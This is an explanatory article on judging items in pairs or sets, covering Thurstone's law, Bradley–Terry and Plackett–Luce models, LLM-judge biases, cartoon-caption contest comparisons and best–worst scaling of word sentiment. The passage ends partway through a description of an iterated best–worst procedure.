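# Judging items in pairs or in sets: evidence from human raters and language-model judges

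## The judgment formats and the models behind them

Comparative judgment is a way to measure qualities that can't be measured directly, such as the merit of an essay or the usefulness of an answer. An evaluator shows a judge two or more items, asks which is better, and uses many such judgments to build a ranking or a scale. Psychologists have used the method since the 1920s, and it is now used in school examinations, consumer research, chess ratings and the development of AI systems. The judge can be a person or a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to follow written instructions. An LLM that scores, compares or ranks items is called an LLM judge.

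In the classic format, the judge compares two items at a time. Showing more items at once can improve a ranking for three reasons. One verdict on many items can carry more information than one verdict on two, repeated looks at the same item let random errors cancel, and the judge may make better judgments with more items in view. An evaluator cannot tell from the improved ranking alone which reason applies, and can establish the third only after ruling out the other two.

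### Four answers, six formats

Suppose someone asks why ice floats on water and gets four answers, summarized here: (A) freezing locks water molecules into an open lattice, so ice weighs less than the same volume of liquid water; (B) ice is less dense than water; (C) ice contains trapped air; (D) cold things rise. A is correct and complete, B is correct but incomplete, C is mostly wrong, and D is completely wrong. An evaluator can present these answers to a judge in six ways.

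| Format | What the judge sees | What the judge returns | Pairs settled, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise rating | One answer alone | A score, say 9 out of 10 for A | None directly |
| Pairwise judgment | Two answers | The better one (some versions allow a tie) | 1 |
| Listwise ranking | Three or more answers | A full order: A, B, C, D | 6 |
| Best-of-set choice | Three or more answers | The single best: A | 3 |
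| Best–worst choice | A small set, usually four | The best and the worst: A and D | 5 |
| Group comparison | Two whole groups | The better group: A and D together, or B and C together | None |

Four answers make six pairs, and the last column counts how many of those pairs a single verdict puts in order. If a judge names A as best and D as worst, only the order of B and C is unknown. A full ranking picks one of 24 possible orders, while a pairwise judgment picks one of two outcomes. However, the six pairs in a ranking come from a single judgment, so they are not six independent votes. Most work with LLM judges uses the pointwise, pairwise and listwise forms, according to *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026).

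Pointwise ratings order items only through differences between scores, and those differences are coarser than the scale allows. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three LLM judges score 15,406 answers in several formats. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 values, mostly multiples of five, and the scale was equivalent to one with about 7 to 12 equally used levels. Two or more answers shared the top score for 40 to 47 percent of the prompts. When the judges could only accept or reject an answer, that share rose to 77 or 78 percent.

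"Judging a set" can mean judging the individual items in it or judging the group as a whole. In a listwise ranking, a best-of-set choice or a best–worst choice, the judge sees the items together, but the verdict is still about individual items. In a group comparison, the judge compares one group with another. Suppose A is the best of four answers and D is the worst. A judge who wants one excellent answer will prefer A and D to B and C, while a judge who dislikes the worst errors may prefer B and C. We can't infer from either preference how A compares with B, and both are hard to interpret until the evaluator has said whether a group should be judged by its best member, its average, its variety or something else.

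The formats also mix in practice. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that annotators for SummEval, a widely used collection of machine-written summaries, looked at five summaries at once but gave each a score from 1 to 5. Those scores look like pointwise ratings, but the annotators chose them with the other summaries in view.

### Thurstone's noisy impressions

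People who compare the same two handwriting samples twice do not always give the same answer. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure how far apart items are. He proposed that each look at an item produces an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the judge prefers whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. The typical values of A and B are therefore close together if A wins about half the time, and far apart relative to the fluctuation if A nearly always wins.

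The law itself reads:

distance between A and B = x × √(p² + q² − 2rpq)

Here p and q are the spreads (standard deviations) of the impressions A and B make, and r is the correlation between the two impressions within one judgment. The value x is the point on a standard bell curve where the area below it equals the share of comparisons that A wins. In the simplest case, which Thurstone called Case V, both spreads are equal and r is zero, so the distance is about 1.41 times x, in units of one spread. If A beats B two times in three, x is 0.43 and the typical values lie 0.61 spreads apart.

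The correlation r matters for the choice of format, and Thurstone described two effects that move it in opposite directions. A judge in a generous mood sees more merit than usual in both specimens, which makes r positive, and the shared generosity cancels out in the comparison. If r were 0.5, A would win about 73 percent of the time instead of 67 at the same distance of 0.61. Scores given on separate occasions do not get this benefit. The second effect is contrast, in which an unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look poorer and r becomes negative. Thurstone expected contrast to be strong for lifted weights and shades of grey but slight for complex things such as handwriting or children's drawings, so he set r to zero for the complex things. He left that expectation to be tested by experiment.

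The same model of impressions also distinguishes averaging from better judging. The mean of four independent impressions has half the spread of one impression, whatever the format. Better judging would mean that individual impressions vary less, or that the typical impression is closer to the quality being judged.

### The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive number, its strength, and derives from it the chance of winning a pair. With strengths a and b:

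P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

Ernst Zermelo worked out the Bradley-Terry model for chess tournaments in the 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. If A, B and C have strengths 4, 2 and 1, then A beats B with probability 4/(4+2), or 2/3. B beats C with probability 2/3 as well, and A beats C with probability 4/5. Only the ratios between strengths matter, so strengths of 8, 4 and 2 would give the same predictions. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) explains that the odds multiply along a chain, so odds of 2 to 1 for A over B and 2 to 1 for B over C give 4 to 1 for A over C. An evaluator can therefore estimate how A would fare against C before any judge has compared them.

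In practice, the strengths are estimated from the wins. The standard method chooses the strengths that make the observed results most probable. With those strengths, each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. The method fails when an item has never lost, because any finite strength would give it some expected losses.

Thurstone's account gives his own model if the fluctuations in the impressions follow a bell curve, and exactly the Bradley–Terry model if they follow a skewed curve known as the Gumbel distribution. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models usually fit data almost equally well, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience.

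Rankings call for an extension, the Plackett–Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of best-of-set choices: first the best of all the items, then the best of those that remain, and so on down. At each step an item's chance equals its strength divided by the total strength of the items still available. For three items:

P(A first, B second, C third) = a / (a + b + c) × b / (b + c)

With strengths 4, 2 and 1, this comes to 4/7 × 2/3 = 8/21, or about 38 percent. The reverse order, C, B, A, has a probability of 1/21. Three of the six possible orders place A above B, and their probabilities (8/21, 4/21 and 2/21) add up to 14/21, or 2/3, the same as the Bradley–Terry probability that A beats B. Plackett–Luce thus contains Bradley–Terry, so a ranking of three and a direct comparison of two should lead to the same strengths if the model holds.

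That proviso includes a strong assumption, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the odds between two items do not depend on what else the judge sees. In a pair, A beats B with probability 2/3, so the odds are 2 to 1. When C is added, the chances of coming first are 4/7 for A and 2/7 for B, and the odds between them are still 2 to 1. The psychologist Duncan Luce made this assumption an axiom in 1959 and showed that it and the models imply each other. Any way of choosing that obeys the axiom must give each item a fixed strength, and *Choosing to Rank* (2018) adds that a ranking built from such choices always follows a Plackett–Luce model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey, records frequent criticism of the assumption as too restrictive, and experiments with added options have tested it directly. Neither model allows for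 context effects, in which the other items on display change the preference between two items.

Both models also rule out circular preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. They assume transitivity, meaning that a judge who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. For judges whose choices vary, transitivity has to be stated in probabilities, and Bradley–Terry implies a demanding version. If A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A must beat C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Fang and colleagues note that a full table of winning probabilities for n items has n(n − 1)/2 free entries, while Bradley–Terry has only n − 1 free strengths. For 100 items, that is 4,950 against 99. Having fewer parameters makes the model practical with sparse data but prevents it from expressing every pattern of preference.

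Position bias is a tendency to favour an item because of where it appears in the display or prompt. The basic formulas do not include position, so evaluators commonly show each pair in both orders.

### The Borda count

The simplest way to combine verdicts is the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, which requires no statistical model. Each item gets one point for every item a judge ranks below it. If three judges rank four answers A-B-C-D, B-A-C-D and A-B-D-C, then A gets 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 points, B gets 7, C gets 2 and D gets 1. With pairwise judgments, an item's score is the number of comparisons it wins.

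When every item has been compared with every other equally often, counting wins and fitting a Bradley–Terry model give the same order. The orders can differ when the schedule is uneven. If B has mostly met a strong item and C a weak one, C may finish with more wins than B for that reason alone. A Bradley–Terry fit corrects for the strength of the opponents, which a plain count ignores. Counting is quick and robust, so Fang and colleagues still list it as one alternative for data that do not fit the model.

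### Reliable and wrong

*Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) defines reliability, for educational tests, as the extent to which scores stay consistent across occasions, editions of a test or raters. Validity, according to the American professional standards for testing quoted in Shepard (2016), is how well evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores for a given use. A judge may therefore be valid for one purpose, such as assessing grammar, but not for another, such as assessing physics.

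If answer C, on trapped air, runs to a full page, a judge who always prefers the longest answer will put it first every time. That verdict is perfectly reliable but wrong. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random errors damage reliability, while systematic errors damage validity. Averaging removes only random errors, so combining a hundred of this judge's verdicts would make the wrong order look certain.

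Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that an LLM judge that always picks whichever answer comes first would agree with itself perfectly and have the largest possible position bias. They found milder cases in their tests. On a position-bias scale where 0 is an even split and 0.5 is a judge that always picks the same slot, Qwen 3 8B scored 0.192 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.125, although both had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95. Much of that consistency came from running the models at the setting that makes their output least random. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias, with a score of 0.004.

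Agreement with people does not prove that a judge is valid either. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) test whether a judge keeps its verdict when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged, and whether it changes its verdict when a small edit alters that quality. LLM judges that scored 0.945 on the first test scored only 0.319 on the second. Simple programs that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a standard set of paired answers, so a judge could match many of those votes without weighing the content.

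### What a fair comparison holds constant

An evaluator who wants to know whether one format works better than another has to keep the question, the items, and the total time or number of model calls the same.

Switching judgment formats can accidentally change the question put to the judge. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists helpfulness, accuracy and clarity as criteria in its sample prompt for pointwise scoring, but replaces clarity with depth of explanation in its sample prompt for pairwise comparison. Anyone who switched between these prompts and saw the ranking change could not tell whether the format or the criterion was responsible. Studies that check LLM judges against SummEval have the same problem. The LLM judges and the human annotators rate the same summaries, but Chehbouni and colleagues found LLM judges scoring them alone or in pairs, on different scales and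 sometimes with different definitions of fluency from those the annotators had.

The gap between formats in the number of model calls grows even faster. Judging four answers takes four calls with pointwise ratings, one with a listwise ranking, and six with all pairs, or twelve if each pair is shown in both orders. Comparing twelve pairwise calls with one ranking is partly a test of averaging, since the same twelve calls could produce twelve rankings with the answers in shuffled orders. Calls are only a rough unit, because a prompt with four answers is longer than a prompt with two. For human judges, the natural budget is time. Ranking four answers takes longer than choosing between two, so accuracy per hour is more informative than accuracy per verdict.

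The study by Gondara and colleagues is useful because it fixed the pool of answers, the decoding settings and the number of answers to select, though not the number of calls. Scores on the 0–100 scale correlated with reference scores from GPT-4 at 0.53 to 0.72, depending on the judge, while win rates from a tournament of all pairs correlated at only 0.06 to 0.30. Much of this gap has explanations other than a weakness in pairwise judgment. Each pair ran only once, with the earlier-listed answer always in the first slot, and one judge ended up selecting the first-listed of four answers 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected by chance. A win rate also compares an answer only with others for the same prompt, so the best of a weak set can score as high as the best of a strong one. Finding the top answer within a prompt is a more suitable test, and the DeepSeek judge did so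 61 percent of the time with the scale and 54 percent with the tournament.

The measure used to compare judgment formats can itself favour one of them, depending on how it treats ties. Suppose the true order of three answers is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B and rejects C. One common version of Kendall's rank correlation gives this judge 0.67, and another gives 0.82 because it reduces the penalty for ties. An evaluator who has to pick a single answer from these verdicts will still choose A only half the time.

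## Cartoon captions: groups of ten against single pairs

The New Yorker magazine runs a weekly contest in which readers write captions for a cartoon. Because each cartoon attracts thousands of captions, an evaluator can show a judge two or twenty at a time and compare the results. Zhang, Jain and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with people and language models in *Humor in AI*, using more than 250 million ratings of over 2.2 million captions from eight years of contests.

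### How the crowd sets the ranks

Visitors to the contest's voting page rate captions as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny, and their ratings determine the ranking of all the captions for a cartoon. *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which uses the same data, reports that more than 6,000 captions arrive each week. Each caption receives about 114 ratings on average, but a bandit algorithm shows promising captions to more people, so the top ranks are based on more votes than the lower ones.

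The reference order therefore comes from averaging many people's pointwise ratings. A judge counts as correct when it agrees with that order, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the contest's voters.

### Three questions about the same captions

For each of 200 contests, Zhang and colleagues took the captions ranked 1–10 and the captions ranked 1000–1009. Judges compared the two groups in three formats. In the pairwise format, the judge sees one caption from each group and picks the funnier. In the group format, the judge sees all twenty captions and decides which group of ten is funnier overall. In the best-pick format, the judge picks the funniest caption in each group, then the funnier of those two. Guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time in every format.

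The main language-model judge was GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from late 2023 that newer models have long since replaced, so its scores are best read as history. In the comparison below, it worked from descriptions of the cartoons written by people for an earlier benchmark by Hessel (2023), in *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?*

| Judge | Question | Agreement with the crowd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
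| GPT-4 Turbo, human-written descriptions | One caption against one | 66.5% ± 3.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, human-written descriptions | Ten against ten, overall | 77.5% ± 3.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, human-written descriptions | Best pick from each ten | 60% ± 3.5 |
| Crowd workers | One caption against one | about 61% |
| Crowd workers | Ten against ten | 57–59% |
| One expert | Ten against ten | 94% ± 2.8 |

The margins are one standard error, and those for GPT-4 Turbo follow from the 200 contests. If we treat the formats as separate samples, the 11-point gain from pairs to groups has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. The 17.5-point drop from the group question to the best pick is clearer, at almost four standard errors. The 6.5-point difference between pairs and best picks could easily be due to chance.

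The gain was also small for some other combinations of model and input, so the 11-point gain does not hold for language models in general. Crowd workers scored two to four points lower on groups than on pairs, a difference too small to show that groups made their judgments worse. Zhang and colleagues print one of the crowd figures as "57.5.42". If that stands for 57 ± 5.42, the figure is based on only about 83 judgments. Explaining why people and models might react differently to a larger set requires evidence from other experiments.

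The expert's 94 percent is the highest score in the table, but it can't show whether groups are easier than pairs because the expert has no pairwise score. The score's margin of error also implies about 70 judgments instead of 200.

All three questions have the same correct answer in this experiment because every caption in the top group outranks every caption in the lower one. A judge can still be good at answering one question and poor at another. For example, a few very weak captions can lower the overall impression of a group without affecting its best caption. If the groups overlapped in quality, the correct answers could differ too, as with the four answers about ice.

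Two details of the procedure further complicate the comparison. The worked examples in the prompts were single pairs, even when the question was about groups, which may have lowered the group score. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the model strongly favoured whichever group was labelled A, and they corrected for this by moving the threshold for counting a verdict as A. Simply asking the model for its choice would probably have produced a score below 77.5 percent.

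### What averaging alone would give

Thurstone's model of noisy impressions can estimate how much averaging over ten captions should help. The figures that follow are calculated from GPT-4 Turbo's pairwise score; Zhang and colleagues did not report them.

Let D be the typical difference between the impressions made by a top caption and a lower one, and let s be the spread of that difference from pair to pair. The judge picks the top caption with probability Φ(D/s), where Φ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. A pairwise score of 66.5 percent means that D/s = Φ⁻¹(0.665), or about 0.43. If the judge averages ten independent impressions for each group, D stays the same, but the spread falls to s/√10. The expected score is then:

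Φ(√10 × Φ⁻¹(0.665)) = Φ(1.35) ≈ 0.91

GPT-4 Turbo scored 77.5 percent, well short of 91. To find how many independent captions per group would produce the observed score, we can run the calculation backwards:

(Φ⁻¹(0.775) / Φ⁻¹(0.665))² = (0.755 / 0.426)² ≈ 3.1

So the model did about as well on groups of ten as the formula predicts for groups of three. The estimate of three is rough, because moving the pairwise score by one standard error in either direction changes it to about two or about five.

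The evaluator could also split the captions into ten pairs, with one caption from each group, ask about each pair separately, and take the majority verdict. If each verdict is independently right 66.5 percent of the time, and a coin toss settles any 5–5 tie, the majority is right about 85 percent of the time. That is less than 91 percent because a vote records only which caption won each pair, not by how much. The majority would still be more accurate than the single group verdict, but it would take ten times as many calls. Both methods use the same twenty captions, although the ten pairwise prompts each repeat the cartoon's description and the worked examples.

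Under the same model, comparing two groups of ten by their best captions should be more accurate than comparing two random captions, because the strongest of ten impressions varies less than a single impression. If impressions are normally distributed, the expected score is about 77 percent.

| Method | Expected with independent errors | GPT-4 Turbo's score |
|---|---|---|
| One pair | 66.5% (the starting point) | 66.5% |
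| Average of ten captions per group | 91% | 77.5% |
| Majority over ten separate pairs | 85% | No figure |
| Best pick from each group | 77% | 60% |

The best-pick prediction almost equals the score on the group question. This may be a coincidence rather than a sign that GPT-4 Turbo judged each group by its most striking caption, since it scored only 60 percent when the prompt asked it to do that. A judge that occasionally overrates a poor caption by a wide margin would do worse on best picks than the bell curve predicts, because one such mistake decides the whole comparison but counts for only a tenth of an average over ten captions.

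The independence assumption is almost certainly wrong. All twenty captions belong to one cartoon, so a judge that misses the cartoon's point misjudges many of them at once. *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (Vural, Kukul and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model that noticed wordplay about a plane but missed the cartoon's reference to Superman. A consistent taste that differs from the crowd's, such as a liking for puns, has a similar effect. If errors in different pairs from the same contest had a correlation of 0.24, ten captions would provide only about as much information as three independent ones, which is enough to explain the observed score.

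Differences between cartoons can produce the same shortfall. Suppose a judge guesses on half of the cartoons and gets 83 percent of pairs right on the other half, so its overall pairwise score is again 66.5 percent. Averaging ten captions raises its accuracy to nearly 100 percent on the second half but leaves it at 50 percent on the first, so the group score is about 75 percent. A majority over ten pairs would also reach about 75 percent, so the method that needs more judgments would lose its advantage.

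Averaging could therefore account for GPT-4 Turbo's whole 11-point improvement on groups, even with a good deal of shared error, so the improvement isn't evidence that the model judged individual captions better when it saw more of them at once. The shortfall from 91 percent doesn't show that seeing more captions made its judgments worse either. To separate these possibilities, an evaluator would need to collect verdicts on ten separate pairs from each of the same contests and compare their majority with the group verdict.

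### Experts, fine-tuning and harder pairs

Zhou and colleagues kept comparing captions in pairs and tried to improve the judge. They used 379 contests, 279 for training and 100 for testing, and added a harder comparison between captions ranked 30–39 and those ranked 300–309. They also found mistakes in 23.5 percent of the cartoon descriptions written by GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. In one, GPT-4o mistook a hot-dog seller and a customer at a pyramid for two tourists with a map. Correcting the descriptions raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the easier pairs from 70 to 73 percent.

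Training on the crowd's preferences helped far more. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 5,580 caption pairs, together with explanations of the jokes from another OpenAI model, o1-preview. Its agreement with this particular crowd reached 82.4 percent, compared with 67.3 percent for prompting alone, without showing it more captions at a time. Asking GPT-4o to answer as a lawyer, a literature student or a cartoonist made little difference.

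Vural and colleagues used the same two rank comparisons with newer models and gave the models the cartoon images. Their pairwise scores are the newest on this split.

| Judge | Study | Ranks 1–10 v. 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 v. 300–309 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | Zhou and colleagues | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| o1 | Zhou and colleagues | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned with explanations | Zhou and colleagues | 82.4% | 63.2% |
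| Five experts, average | Zhou and colleagues | 78% | 61.6% |
| Five experts, majority vote | Zhou and colleagues | 84% | 66% |
| o4-mini | Vural and colleagues | 60.2% | 51.4% |
| o3 | Vural and colleagues | 69.1% | 54.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1, text descriptions | Vural and colleagues | 56.9% | 47.1% |
| One expert captionist | Vural and colleagues | 60% | 40% |
| Non-experts | Vural and colleagues | 54.7% | 52.3% |

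The prompted models still score close to GPT-4 Turbo's 66.5 percent, but even o3 dates from 2025, and the table doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026. Small samples are also a problem. Zhou and colleagues measured 73 to 76.5 percent for GPT-4o with most of their prompts in a test on 200 pairs, but it scored 67.3 percent on the full test set. That drop is almost as large as the gain Zhang and colleagues found for groups.

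The best expert was Bob Mankoff, a former cartoon editor of the New Yorker, who scored 85.3 percent on the easier pairs. Zhou and colleagues also report 90 percent for expert performance in their text, which does not match their table. Mankoff's score is the closest available pairwise comparison to the 94 percent that an expert scored on groups in the earlier study. The gap of about nine points suggests that experts, unlike the crowd workers, may do better with groups of captions. However, the two studies used different contests, and the experts' easier pairs always set the top-ranked caption against the one ranked 1000.

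The five experts' votes also let us test averaging across judges. The experts were 78 percent accurate on average, so if their errors were independent, a majority vote would be about 93 percent accurate. The actual majority vote was 84 percent accurate, with a standard error of 5.2 points. Zhou and colleagues report strong agreement among the experts, as we would expect if they tended to make the same mistakes.

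Disagreeing with the crowd may not be a mistake. Vural and colleagues' expert captionist got every pair right in the earlier benchmark's ranking task, which they say was built from the contest's finalists. The same expert got only 60 percent of the easier pairs right in the crowd's ranking. They attribute the difference to editors valuing originality and craft, while the crowd prefers broader appeal. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhou and colleagues' five experts often sided with the crowd.

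*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) uses the editors' three finalists from each contest, rather than crowd ratings, as its standard of humour. A simple classifier separated finalists from other entries with a score of 0.996, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it relied on differences in formatting. Without those differences, the score fell to 0.730. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen finalist above a randomly chosen non-finalist, so 0.730 amounts to a pairwise accuracy of 73 percent.

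### One top caption among ten

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks for language models, includes a task based on the contest. The model has to pick the one top-ten caption from a set of ten, where the other nine ranked lower. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. GPT-4o found the top-ten caption 23 percent of the time, DeepSeek-R1 20 percent and o3-mini, at its high setting, 16 percent.

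Most of the gap between these scores and the higher pairwise ones comes from the number of options. If GPT-4o picks the better caption in 67.3 percent of pairs, the Bradley–Terry model gives the top caption about 2.06 times the strength of a lower one. Under Plackett–Luce, the top caption's chance of being picked over nine such captions is 2.06 / (2.06 + 9), or about 19 percent. For o3-mini, which scored 60.7 percent on pairs in Zhou and colleagues' test, the same calculation gives about 15 percent. Both predictions are a little below the observed scores. The two tests used different prompts and may have drawn the weaker captions from different ranks, so the match is only approximate. Still, the results don't suggest that having ten options made these models worse at judging captions.

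Newer models have beaten the 2025 results on the benchmark as a whole. LLM Stats' *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* leaderboard lists an overall score of 74.4 percent for Google's Gemma 4 31B, compared with 44.8 percent for the best model at the benchmark's launch. The leaderboard has no separate score for the caption task, so we can't tell from it how well Gemma 4 judges captions.

Two other recent papers, *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026) and *Anamnesis* (2026), have models choose between two captions, while *Which LLMs Get the Joke?* (2025) tests whether models can explain the jokes. No published study appears to have repeated the comparison of ten captions against ten with current models.

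## Word sentiment: picking the best and worst of four

Best–worst scaling, like a comparison between two groups of captions, shows several items at once. It turns many best–worst choices into a score for each item, whereas the group comparison does not rank individual captions. Jordan Louviere devised the method in 1987 at the University of Alberta, and market researchers call it MaxDiff. In language research, its main test against ratings used words and short phrases, which raters judged by how positive or negative they sound.

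### From choices to scores

The evaluator first decides which items appear together. For N items, researchers usually draw 1.5N to 2N random sets of four, with no item repeated within a set and every item appearing about equally often. With 2N sets, each item appears in eight. As with the four answers about ice, each response shows the order of five of the six pairs in its set, and a response to another set may show the order of the sixth.

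An item's score is the share of its appearances in which raters chose it as best, minus the share in which they chose it as worst:

score = (times best − times worst) / times shown

The score runs from −1 to 1. Suppose a rater who always orders six words as wonderful, good, okay, dull, bad, horrible judges these six sets:

| Set | Most positive | Most negative |
|---|---|---|
| okay, dull, bad, horrible | okay | horrible |
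| wonderful, dull, bad, horrible | wonderful | horrible |
| wonderful, good, bad, horrible | wonderful | horrible |
| wonderful, good, okay, horrible | wonderful | horrible |
| wonderful, good, okay, dull | wonderful | dull |
| good, okay, dull, bad | good | bad |

Each word appears four times. "Wonderful" is best every time and scores 1, while "horrible" is worst every time and scores −1. "Good" and "okay" are each best once, so both score 0.25, and "dull" and "bad" both score −0.25. The rater put "good" above "okay" in the last set, so their tie comes from which sets were drawn. If the rater judged all 15 possible sets of four, "good" would score 0.4 and "okay" 0.1.

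A statistical model related to Plackett–Luce can correct for an uneven draw, but counting gives similar results in practice, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) note in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*.

Disagreement between raters is useful here, as it was for Thurstone, because it shows that two words are close in sentiment. Mohammad and Kiritchenko, in *Best-Worst Scaling vs. Rating Scale Annotation*, therefore judge quality by whether a second group of raters would reproduce the final scores, rather than by ordinary agreement between raters.

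Like win rates, the scores are relative to the collection, so the least pleasant word in a list of pleasant ones would still score close to −1.

### The comparison with ratings

Kiritchenko and Mohammad had crowd workers judge 3,207 English terms in two formats. About half of the terms were single words, and the rest were short phrases combining such words with a negator ("nothing wrong"), a modal verb or an adverb of degree. In the rating format, twenty workers scored each term from −4 to 4. In the best–worst format, ten workers judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms. Each format therefore produced 64,140 responses, 20 times the number of terms.

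No one knows the true sentiment of a word, so the study measured reliability. The researchers split the responses at random into two halves, calculated a full set of scores from each half, and correlated the two rankings. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the correlations.

| Terms | Number | Best–worst | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 3,207 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Single words | 1,621 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
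| Phrases with a modal verb | 418 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Phrases with a negator | 444 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Positive phrases with a negator | 83 | 0.79 | 0.17 |

The small overall gap matters because 0.95 is already high, and raising reliability further takes many more ratings. Raters would have to score each term about 26 times instead of ten to reach 0.98, according to the standard formula for how reliability grows with more data. The gap was widest when the researchers used about 5N responses or fewer, which is as many as most language projects collect. Best–worst scaling reached 0.95 with 3N responses, while ratings needed 10N.

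A best–worst response takes more work than a rating, however. Three best–worst responses per term show each term twelve times, so the two formats needed a similar number of looks at each term. *A Comparison of Emotion Annotation Approaches for Text* (2018) analysed the time stamps from the word-sentiment data and found that a best–worst response took about twice as long as a rating. Three of them therefore take about as long as six ratings, so the time saved is closer to 40 percent than to the 70 percent reduction in responses.

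The split-half test may also slightly overstate the reliability of best–worst scaling. Both halves contained the same sets, so each term was compared with the same other terms in both. A tie like the one between "good" and "okay" would appear in both halves and count as consistency, even though it resulted from how the terms happened to be grouped. The effect was probably modest, since reliability hardly changed when the researchers used N, 1.5N or 2N different sets with the same total number of responses.

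With all 20N responses, the scores from the two formats correlated at 0.93. For the 83 positive phrases with a negator, the correlation was −0.05. Correlations tend to fall among terms with similar scores in both formats, so this does not explain why only the ratings became so unreliable. Workers were also inconsistent on the rating scale more generally, giving a different number 37 percent of the time when they rated the same term twice.

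Workers gave numbers to single terms in one format and chose between four terms in the other. The study therefore cannot separate the effect of seeing more terms from the effect of choosing instead of giving numbers. No worker judged a pair, so the study also does not show whether sets of four are better than sets of two.

### Best–worst choices against pairs

Claims that best–worst scaling is more efficient than pairwise judgment often compare a sample of best–worst trials with a complete set of pairs. *Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* points out that judging every pair of 50 items takes 1,225 trials, while best–worst scaling takes only 50. Those 50 trials directly show the order of at most 250 pairs. An evaluator could also sample 250 of the 1,225 pairs, which would take five times as many trials as best–worst scaling instead of nearly 25 times as many.

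The advantage of sets over pairs shrinks further when time is counted. In a pilot for *A Comparison of Emotion Annotation Approaches for Text*, volunteers judged the emotions in tweets, using 30 pairs and 18 sets of four. A set took about twice as long as a pair, and the researchers estimated that sets of tweets took 3 to 3.5 times the effort overall. Since a set settles five pairs, best–worst scaling would settle roughly 1.4 to 2.5 times as many pairs per minute. The volunteers preferred pairs, and the researchers dropped best–worst scaling from the main study.

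That main study, on 2,019 tweets, also gives mixed evidence for comparing items rather than rating them. Annotators agreed with each other more about how pleasant and how energetic a tweet was when they used a five-point scale, but more about dominance and surprise when they judged tweets in pairs. The researchers had to devise their own measures of disagreement to compare the formats, so the size of these differences depends partly on those measures.

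The evidence from market research is more favourable. Sawtooth Software's *The MaxDiff System Technical Paper* (2020) describes work by Cohen and Orme in which pairs predicted people's later rankings better than ratings did, and best–worst choices predicted them better still. Sawtooth sells the software for running such surveys, and Orme's research supports its product. The paper also cites a 1978 study in which sets of three to five items gave results similar to those from pairs. *Annotating affective dimensions in user-generated content* compared ratings, pairs and best–worst choices, using 18 annotators and 300 Dutch tweets. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2021 study by De Bruyne and colleagues among those in which comparisons gave more robust rankings than ratings.

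### Three, five or eight items

If sets of four items are more efficient than pairs, sets of eight might be more efficient still. Chrzan and Patterson (2006), in *Testing for the Optimal Number of Attributes in MaxDiff Questions*, tested this in three surveys of travellers, randomly assigning respondents to different set sizes. In one survey, 1,236 people answered 19 best–worst questions about holiday activities and then ranked six of them. The researchers used the best–worst answers to predict those rankings.

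| Items per set | Pairs settled per question | Time for 19 questions | First choice predicted | Rank order predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 of 3 | 207 seconds | 64.1% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 7 of 10 | 292 seconds | 72.1% | 49.8% |
| 8 | 13 of 28 | 361.5 seconds | 75.5% | 49.4% |

Increasing the set from three items to eight more than quadrupled the number of pairs settled and took 75 percent more time. Predictions of people's first choices improved by 11 points, but predictions of the rank order barely changed. The number of settled pairs therefore overstates the benefit of a larger set. The extra pairs all involve the best or the worst item, so they help to identify a favourite but don't show how the items in between rank.

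Bryan Orme had found a similar limit in simulations, which Sawtooth's paper summarizes. Showing more than about five items per set added little precision, and showing more than half of all the items could reduce it, because raters kept choosing the same extremes. Chrzan and Patterson recommend four or five items. People can answer 20 four-item questions in the time they need for 15 seven-item questions. *Taboo language across the globe*, a multi-lab study of words, instead gives six as the best balance between data quality and efficiency.

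### Iterated sets and a plain slider

Ordinary best–worst scaling draws its sets at random. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, proposed an iterated version that works like a sorting algorithm, and tested it on Amazon product reviews:

1. A rater marks the most positive and the most negative of four reviews.
2. Those two reviews stay on display as markers, and the rater judges them again together with two new reviews.
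3. The answer places each new review above the upper marker, between the markers or below the lower one.
4. After all the reviews have had their turn, the procedure starts again inside each of the three groups.

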